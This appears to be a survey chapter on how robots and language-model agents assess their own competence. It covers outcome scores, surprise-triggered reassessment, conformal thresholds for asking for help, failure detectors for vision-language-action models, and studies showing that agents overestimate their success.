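To compute the expected outcome, the software simulates the task many times with its current plan. Each run ends with a total reward, z, which is higher for a quick delivery and much lower if the gang catches the truck. A person sets z*, the lowest acceptable reward. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

UPM = average amount by which z exceeds z* (counting 0 for runs that fall short)

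LPM = average amount by which z falls short of z* (counting 0 for runs that exceed it)

The names stand for upper and lower partial moment, which are measures from finance. In its simplest form, the score is

outcome score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

It runs from −1, when every simulated run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard.

Suppose z* is 0, 70 of 100 simulated runs end at +20, and the other 30 end at −40. The UPM is 0.7 × 20 = 14, the LPM is 0.3 × 40 = 12, and the score is 2/26, or about 0.08. Although 70% of the runs succeed, the robot's confidence score is close to neutral because each failure lands twice as far from z* as each success. The score is therefore not a probability of success. Where only success or failure matters, the software can count runs instead of measuring their distance from z*, which here gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

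Israelsen and colleagues computed the score for the truck on several simulated maps. The score showed no chance of success on a map where the truck could not avoid the gang, and it rose on maps with more escape routes. Because the truck had the best possible plan on each map, the low scores reflected the difficulty of the task rather than a fault in the planner.

The score can hide rare disasters, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with an even chance of gaining 25 or losing 5 scores 0.67, the same as a robot that gains 10 in 99% of runs and loses 198 in the remaining 1%. One remedy is to square each gain and loss before averaging, so that large ones count for more. The first robot then scores 0.92 and the second −0.60.

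No formula can correct for what the simulation leaves out. If the truck's model contains no potholes, the simulated truck never hits one. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich start with a different kind of estimate, based on whether the assumptions behind a robot's design still hold. They train a second model, with four inputs, to judge whether the first estimate is right. In tests on a simulated navigation task and a robot arm, the second model corrected calibration as well as standard rescaling methods. It also achieved very high discrimination, even where the first model's was much lower, which rescaling alone could not have done.

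### Reassessing after a surprise

An estimate made before departure goes out of date when conditions change, but repeating all the simulations every few seconds would take too much computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot repeat them only when its observations diverge from its predictions. The software stores the first batch's forecasts for each later moment, such as how many craters the robot should have in view at step 12, and checks each new observation against them.

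The check uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all the outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the forecast for step 12 is as follows:

| Craters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 7% | 25% | 50% | 15% | 3% |

If the robot detects three craters, the less likely outcomes are none and four, so the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it detects none, only four is less likely, and the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so detecting none triggers a new round of simulations, but detecting three does not. Because an unexpectedly clear road can also trigger a reassessment, the robot can raise its confidence as well as lower it.

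They tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that could choose among three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. It could detect both from up to 10 squares away, so the method could register a surprise before the robot reached the danger. In half the conditions, the obstacles stayed where they appeared on the robot's map. In the other half, they moved at step 10 and the map was not updated.

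One version of the robot picked a destination at random. Another simulated all three routes before leaving and chose the one with the highest confidence. The third did this too, but also reassessed after surprises and could change its destination. Each version made 100 delivery attempts in each world. When the obstacles stayed put, both self-assessing versions made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ from each other. When the obstacles moved, the version that reassessed made more deliveries than either of the others (p ≤ 0.0001 for each comparison). Judging from the test statistics, the choice of method accounted for about 23% of the variation in deliveries in each world.

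The test was favourable because the robot's internal simulator used the same rules of movement as the world it drove in, so only its map could be wrong. The experiment shows that self-assessment helps a robot choose between destinations. But the robot always drove to its best option, however low its confidence, so the experiment did not test whether self-assessment helps a robot decide not to go.

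*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* tests the method on a real wheeled robot, which drove over sandbags and encountered a cardboard box in its path. As in simulation, the surprise index dropped when these obstacles were missing from the robot's model. In a simulated version of the experiment, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full reassessment, which ran a detailed simulator ten times, took about 46 seconds. Raising the threshold made the robot reassess more often, which made its confidence more accurate but took more computing.

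A delay of 46 seconds is long for a drive that was supposed to take a minute, and the researchers did not count it as driving time. The robot could safely wait because a fixed rule made it stop in front of anything that blocked its path. A drone in a gust of wind may not be able to pause while it recalculates its chances. A designer also has to choose which variables to monitor. A robot that checks only its position, for instance, will not detect an overheating motor until the heat affects how it moves.

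### What people do with a robot's report

A robot can act on its estimate of its own competence or report it to a person, who may take over or cancel the task. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied reporting to a person with volunteers in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*. A companion paper on the same 155 people, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gives the details.

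Each participant supervised a simulated robot that had to cross a small map, most of it hidden at the start. They could switch at any time between letting the robot drive itself and steering it by hand, or they could abort the mission. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Participants earned bonus points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each step of manual driving. If the only choices were to abort or let the robot drive, aborting would be better once the chance of failure passed 60%.

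Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the report was based on 100 simulated runs. For others, it was random, to imitate a robot that cannot assess its own abilities. The researchers also made some robots drive badly by having them choose half their moves at random.

Participants did more of the driving when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more to the robot when it reported "good" or "very good". Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. They also aborted more often, so part of the improvement came from giving up on dangerous missions. This is good for safety because the robot survives and can try again.

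Good warnings reduced failures modestly. The companion paper reports an effect size (Cramér's V, from 0 to 1) of 0.22, although its test statistic implies about 0.15. Good driving reduced failures more, with an effect size of 0.35.

People also tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. An overconfident robot could therefore make its supervisor overconfident, and human supervision is a weak safeguard if the supervisor relies mainly on the robot's reports. The evidence on trust is less clear. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* reports an increase in trust, but in the companion paper, informed reports did not significantly raise people's ratings of the robot's reliability (p = 0.25) or capability (p = 0.06).

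*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes a larger experiment on the simplest form of halting, which is not to start. Each of 255 people decided 40 times whether to dispatch the doughnut truck. Some participants received the truck's expected-outcome score, its solver-quality score or both. Either score strongly improved their results without much effect on how long they took to decide. Trust also rose, but less. In both studies, the robots and dangers were simulated, and the participants were online workers who could lose only bonus points. Experienced operators of real machines might respond differently.

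### Asking about an unfamiliar room

A robot in a new kind of place may lack the model of the task that simulation requires, but it can still detect that the place is new. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020), a robot searching a building for people asks a human how well it is doing whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar.

A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar places get similar lists. The software measures the distance d between the current list and the closest one in its memory, and converts it to a probability that the place is familiar:

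P(known) = exp(−d² / S²)

The researchers used a large database of photographs of places to set the constant S so that, on average, a type of place and the type closest to it in the database, such as a park and a forest, get a probability of 0.5. The probability drops quickly because the distance is squared, so a place twice as far away gets about 0.06.

If the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. If the place is familiar, the robot reuses its stored answer for the most similar place. Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated this on images a robot had recorded in an office building. The human marked the robot as competent in the corridors, where people stood upright in plain view, but not in a laboratory, where chairs and desks hid people who were sitting or leaning. When the robot repeated the route, it recognised both places and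 no longer had to ask. It could then have called for help in the laboratory before it missed anyone.

This robot asks when something is unfamiliar, which the novice walkers at the edge of a drop did not reliably do. But familiarity is not the same as competence. A corridor full of smoke might look new even though the robot has a second sensor that works in smoke, and a familiar corridor might contain people lying on the floor, whom the robot has never learned to detect. Burghouts and colleagues report no error rates, so the demonstration shows only that the method can work on one route.

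### Setting a threshold for asking

A robot can be unsure what to do even in a familiar room. If somebody asks it for "the drink" and there are a cola and a sparkling water on the table, it should probably ask which one. But if it asks about everything, it doesn't save anyone any work. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, which decides when to ask using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a list of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

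In KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions and scores each one. The software keeps the actions that score above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from practice situations in which people have marked the right action. Suppose there are 19 of them. For each, the software records the score that the planner gave to the right action, and then ranks the 19 scores from highest to lowest. If the right action should be on the list at least 80% of the time, the cut-off is the 16th highest score. To see why, imagine adding one new situation to the 19. If it resembles them, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 16 of those 20 places, or 80%, it is at or above the cut-off. In general, with n practice situations and an accepted error rate of ε, the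 cut-off is the k-th highest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

Say that the 16th highest score is 0.25. The robot then gets two requests:

| Possible action | "Bring me the drink" | "Bring me the drink with sugar" |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the cola | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Bring the sparkling water | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Bring the empty glass | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For the first request, two actions pass the cut-off, so the robot asks. For the second, only the cola passes, so the robot brings it. If the owner wants the right action on the list 95% of the time, the cut-off drops to the lowest of the 19 scores, say 0.08. The sparkling water then passes along with the cola, so under this stronger guarantee the robot asks about both requests instead of one.

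The guarantee doesn't require the planner's scores to be calibrated, which makes conformal prediction attractive for language models, whose stated confidence is often too high. If a planner often gives low scores to the right action, the cut-off will be low, its lists will be long, and the robot will ask a person for help more often. The guarantee covers the robot's whole performance only if the person also chooses correctly and the robot carries out the action properly.

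The guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. For example, the robot's list of options might include the right action for 80 out of 100 requests. The robot might ask for help with 60 requests, 58 of which have the right action on the list, and act alone on the other 40, getting 22 right. The 80% guarantee holds, but the robot is right only 55% of the time when it acts alone. Users of such a system should therefore measure its accuracy separately for those cases.

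The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new situations are like further draws from the same pool as the practice ones. If a robot calibrated in tidy kitchens is given instructions in a workshop, its planner may assign high confidence to the wrong action. The cut-off would then offer no protection, and the method itself would not detect the change. A familiarity check like that of Burghouts and colleagues could prompt the robot to ask for help when a place is too unlike those in which it was calibrated.

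### Detecting failure in vision-language-action models

KnowNo's question comes before the robot acts, but a robot that picks the right action may still drop the glass. Such failures have become a pressing problem with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in as many as 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. They can attempt almost anything a person can describe, so engineers can't build a separate failure detector for every task.

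*SAFE* is a single failure detector for many tasks. Throughout each attempt, a small network updates a failure score based on the activity in the last layer of the robot's vision-language-action model. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The detector is trained on past attempts that people have marked as successes or failures, but they don't have to mark when each failure began. It can work on new tasks because the model's activity during failures looks similar across tasks.

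In simulation, the researchers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. The table gives the average AUROC for *SAFE* and some of the methods it competed with:

| What the detector uses | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity (*SAFE*, simpler version) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Internal activity (*SAFE*, version with memory) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance between current and past internal activity | 0.81 | 0.74 |
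| Consistency of successive planned movements | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The model's own output probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The detectors work on unseen tasks, though far from perfectly. The simpler version of *SAFE* had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85 on these tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Predicting failure from the model's output probabilities worked little better than guessing on the two set-ups where they were available. As in the language models studied with probes, the network's internal activity contains information about its likely failures that is mostly missing from its outputs.

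*SAFE* also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but with a different guarantee from KnowNo's. The software records how the failure score develops over time in successful attempts, and draws a limit that rises and falls with it:

threshold at time t = average score at time t + margin at time t

The method chooses the margins so that the score stays below the limit throughout at least, say, 95% of successful attempts. This caps the false alarm rate at 5% but does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random scores could meet the same guarantee while missing about 95% of failures, so the guarantee is of little use unless the detector can also tell failures from successes. The researchers also calibrated the threshold on tasks seen in training, so the assumption behind the guarantee may not hold for unseen tasks, where the robot most needs the detector.

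Timing matters as much as accuracy, because an alarm at the end of a failed attempt comes too late to change the outcome. *SAFE* reports the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods it tested. In one example, the robot drops a pot halfway through a task, and the model's internal activity then moves into the region typical of failures. An alarm then could keep the robot from carrying on without the pot, but it would be too late to prevent the drop. In the terms used for software agents, such an alarm is closer to noticing an error than to in-advance confidence.

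Two detectors from 2026 focus on detecting failures early. *FailureSpot* (2026) evaluates its detector moment by moment, comparing its alarms with the time each failure began. Its test is also harder, with three training tasks and seven unseen ones, covering 350 attempts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. Across six real-world tasks, each score did well on some, but only the combination did well on nearly all. Combining scores this way can increase false alarms. If each threshold alone allowed them in 5% of successful attempts, the two together could allow them in up to 10%.

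An alarm is more useful if it identifies what is going wrong. A robot that has lost its grip might try again, while one that has picked up the wrong object might need a new instruction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a detector can identify the type of failure as well as detect it. The best version identified the correct type out of seven 39% of the time on tasks seen in training and 26% of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 14% for guessing. On a real robot with five failure types, accuracy fell from 57% on seen tasks to at most 22% on unseen ones, compared with 20% for guessing. A robot may therefore be able to detect that it is failing at an unfamiliar task without being able to tell why. It would have little basis for choosing a repair, so stopping or calling a person would usually be safer.

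## How well language models predict what they can do

Researchers can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed, whereas detecting failure in a robot's neural network requires reading its internal activity. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two methods. In the first, models proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. In the second, after extra training, models gave the probability that they could answer a question before proposing an answer. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also predicted fairly well which questions they could answer, though their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of task. An agent's success is harder to predict than a quiz answer because its work often takes many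 steps, and any of them can go wrong.

### Estimates made before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with short tasks. They gave Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success on each. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks. They turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved a task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

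Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't, with AUROCs above 0.5. Greater general ability did not reliably improve these predictions. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and most Claude models were worse at telling the tasks apart than several non-Claude models.

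Newer models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three of them on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts, which measure that chance much better than one attempt would. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time and overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, succeeded 42% of the time and overestimated by 38 points. On the harder set, the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates did, so these gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

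GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave every task a 73% chance of success would have scored 0.20 or lower. By this measure, even the better model's estimates were no more accurate than using its average success rate for every task.

The gap was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. All were in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The researchers removed problems that already had solutions and ones with faulty or unclear statements, which left 87. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on these, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%).

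The model solved nine open conjectures in about three weeks, which is impressive, but a mathematician who relied on its forecasts would have wasted a lot of time. It often treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. The problem it rated highest, at 90%, reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

The ratings did help to rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, but with only nine successes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the nine also shared a proof strategy, which further weakens the evidence.

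The design may exaggerate the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems it gives itself a high chance of solving will tend to pick ones where that estimate is too high. But an agent that chooses its own work would do the same, so the result may be a fair guide to how such an agent would perform.

### Deciding which jobs to take

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models would decline tasks they were likely to fail. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract. Past contracts and their results stayed in the conversation so the model could learn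 from them. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model lost its overconfidence entirely. Their average estimates stayed above 50%, though they had failed half the time.

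The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they got little or no better at telling which ones they would succeed at. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of the contracts in the half it rates higher and 40% of those in the other half. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts only the higher-rated half, it earns an average of 20 cents per accepted contract, even though its ratings are no more accurate.

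Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models chose rationally by using their choices to estimate how much each one valued gains and losses. The choices were close to optimal if the stated probabilities were taken as true. Many of the larger models were also cautious, as shown by acceptance rates that fell much more than their probability estimates did. Poor choices can be attributed to the predictions only if the stated probabilities guided those choices. The researchers asked for both a probability and a decision on every contract, so a model may have partly matched its decision to the probability it had stated.

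*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, avoids this problem by not asking for a probability. A model first answers a set of hard questions. It then gets the same questions in a game, where it can answer each one or delegate it to a teammate whose accuracy it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so a model that can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those.

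Eight of 11 models raised their scores this way on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did on short-answer factual questions. The researchers also measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had originally been right. The highest value was 0.32, whereas a model that delegated exactly the questions it would get wrong would score 1. Surface cues, such as the length of a question, may explain some of the correlation, but several models still showed a relationship after the researchers controlled for such cues. These models can apparently use an internal signal to decide when to delegate, but the signal is weak or they use it poorly.

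### How confidence changes during a task

An agent can correct a bad forecast during a long task. Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Most of the estimates did not improve, although the researchers had expected them to. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Only four discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved their discrimination at first. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination later fell below its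 starting level. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average fix changes 107 lines of code. A separate copy of the same model made the estimates. Before the work began, it could read the program but not run or change it. At three points during the work, it read the record so far, and at the end it reviewed the finished code. In another version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

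| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished work, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

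The models' growing doubt during the work did little to distinguish runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. Their confidence in the two groups stayed within five points. Claude's estimates fell further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 64% to 17% and then returned to 61%, while its actual success rate on the same set of tasks was 27%. If the estimates had been calibrated at every stage, they would have averaged 27% each time. New evidence should raise some estimates and lower others, leaving the average unchanged.

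Several differences between the two studies could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks and mostly different models. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The wording of the question seems likely to have contributed, because the copies became confident again as soon as they had finished code to review.

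Finished code may look more convincing than it should. In one case, a copy gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it had no way to look up. After seeing a plausible attempt, a copy gave it 82%, but the attempt failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the result did, though the differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70).

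Looking for bugs made the reviewers less overconfident. The share of failed attempts that they rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. In one failed attempt, a reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs traced the code further, found that another function would leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered ratings by about the same amount whether the code worked or not, so rescaling the original ratings would have worked as well. Gemini's ratings fell more for failed code (18 points) than for working code (5 points), as did Claude's (16 and 8). This suggests the search turned up real information, though neither difference was statistically significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review with GPT-5.2-Codex, from $0.23 to $0.52.

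### Knowing the task and knowing oneself

An agent could predict which tasks it will solve just by recognising which tasks are hard for everyone. Suvarna and colleagues describe a task on which GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both rated their chances at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, however, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

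*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well overall by knowing only how difficult each task is. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But its AUROC for telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task is 0.5, because it gives them the same score.

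The usual AUROC is a weighted average of these two kinds of comparison:

AUROC over all runs = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

where w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same model working on the same task. In the collections of agent runs that the researchers studied, w was below 0.07%, so the within-task figure had almost no effect on the total.

They then trained predictors on the first few turns of each run and compared them with a score that used only the task's usual failure rate for that model. The table shows the results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models:

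| Information available | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In another collection, from a stronger model, the within-task figure stayed at about 0.5 through 20 turns. Probes that read two other models' internal activity did little better, averaging 0.51. Across 17 models, the more capable models' failures were generally harder to predict within a task, but the models also differed in other ways.

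These were outside predictors, so the results don't directly measure what information an agent's stated confidence contains, though they do affect how to interpret it. The AUROCs that Barkan and Kaddour and their colleagues report also pool many tasks, so a high value would not have shown that an agent could recognise when a run was going wrong.

This is a smaller problem for estimates made before the work starts, because there is no run to judge yet. An agent deciding whether to begin mainly needs to know how often it succeeds at similar tasks, which is a fact about its capability limit. It is harder to tell whether the agent knows its own success rate or only how difficult the task is for models in general.

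Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, separate failures caused by a hard task, a weak model or a bad run, using seven models' attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They scored each task by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. This score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, although it used no information about the model being tested. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of a run reached only about 0.63. When two models had attempted the same task, these predictors mostly rated the model that was weaker overall as more likely to fail. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, they ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

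The same study looked at repeated attempts by two Llama models at 522 tasks. Differences in task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated attempts accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being especially good at particular tasks. Models from different companies may have more distinct strengths than these two.

If this pattern holds more widely, a useful self-model for coding could be quite simple. An agent would need to judge which tasks are hard and accurately estimate its overall success rate. Current models can partly judge difficulty but are poor at estimating their success rate. Variation between attempts also limits how accurate a forecast can be. If an agent solves a task half of the time, the best estimate it can make before an attempt is 50%, however well it knows its own abilities.

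### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own results better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on exam questions from many subjects. They trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly and whether the other model would. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

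Those percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would score about the same. But Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns in other models and without the extra training. When the predictors were also given Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

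Records of past results helped more. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained separately on each model's record. Its AUROC was also 0.265 higher than that of the much larger Llama3-70B's own confidence.

Studies of how models behave, rather than whether they succeed, mostly agree. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would act in various situations. When the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with what they did. Giving them a record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 using the same records, and models did no better with their own records than with another model's.

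*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also finds that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and suggests that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

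*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence on the other side. It had models explain their answers and measured how much each explanation helped another model predict what the first would do next. A model's explanation of its own behaviour helped more than an explanation written by a model from a different family, even when that model was stronger. Some of the advantage may come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering.

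In an earlier experiment, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that models best predict models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have an advantage in predicting themselves because they share the concepts that produced the behaviour, but that these experiments do not show that a model observes its own processing.

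A model could also use this kind of knowledge without reporting it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a second game, in which researchers told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could reconstruct its first answer could avoid repeating it. Several models changed their answers more often than when the researchers told them the first answer had been lost. The researchers consider this limited success and suspect that most of the models used some other strategy.

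The evidence leans against language models having special access to whether they will succeed at a task. An agent without such access can still have a useful self-model, but it would have to learn its limits from results, much as infants learn which slopes they can get down.

### Training confidence on real outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave an agent this kind of experience. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. At each step it chose an action and stated the probability that it would eventually complete the chore. It attempted each chore six times during training. The software labelled every step of an attempt with the final outcome Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and rewarded the stated confidence c:

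Brier reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent can change only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. With a 20% chance of success, the agent averages 0.84 if it states 20% and 0.35 if it states 90%. It also received a reward for completing the chore and, in every version, a small bonus for avoiding extreme probabilities or for varying its confidence.

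Across four versions of the training, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its chores. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning to expect failure, as average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably because failed attempts lasted longer. An agent that gave 5.7% as its confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better). The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so they were at best slightly better.

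The agent did learn something more useful about the chores. Over the first three steps of each attempt, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In a check on 64 chores before training, it always answered exactly 50% at the first step. After training, it could partly tell from the first step which chores it would fail.

The gain was weaker within a task. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same chore, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, which was not a reliable improvement. At most 20 chores had both successful and failed attempts, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain. In a second text game, TextWorld, discrimination within a task improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full attempt.

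The training method may explain this. If all six attempts at a chore fail, every step in them receives the same label, and the agent learns that the chore is hopeless but nothing about what separates a good attempt from a bad one. Hathidara suggests that future training should contrast attempts at the same task.

In another experiment, Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts instead of live ones, and its AUROC rose in all three environments, in one case from 0.46 to 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained confidence in two of the three. Simple cues can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge, so a confidence signal needs to beat such a formula before it counts as evidence that an agent can foresee failure.

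The exact form of the reward mattered little. In a simulated online shop, six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when training did not reward confidence. These are small models in simple worlds, and each live version had only one training run. Even so, the live results show that an agent can learn to make better forecasts without getting worse at its work.

### People, and models that guess

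People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (Cash and colleagues, 2025), which Barkan and colleagues cite, asked people and language models to predict their performance on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' confidence was typically at least as accurate as people's, and their discrimination was similar to what Barkan and colleagues found on coding tasks. Many of the models were more overconfident after answering than before. Another study that Barkan and colleagues cite found that models' calibration varied less with task difficulty than people's did.

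Barkan and colleagues have no human results for long programming tasks, and collecting them would be expensive. The average person may also be too low a standard for an agent that does risky work, since a small fraction of people are quite well calibrated.

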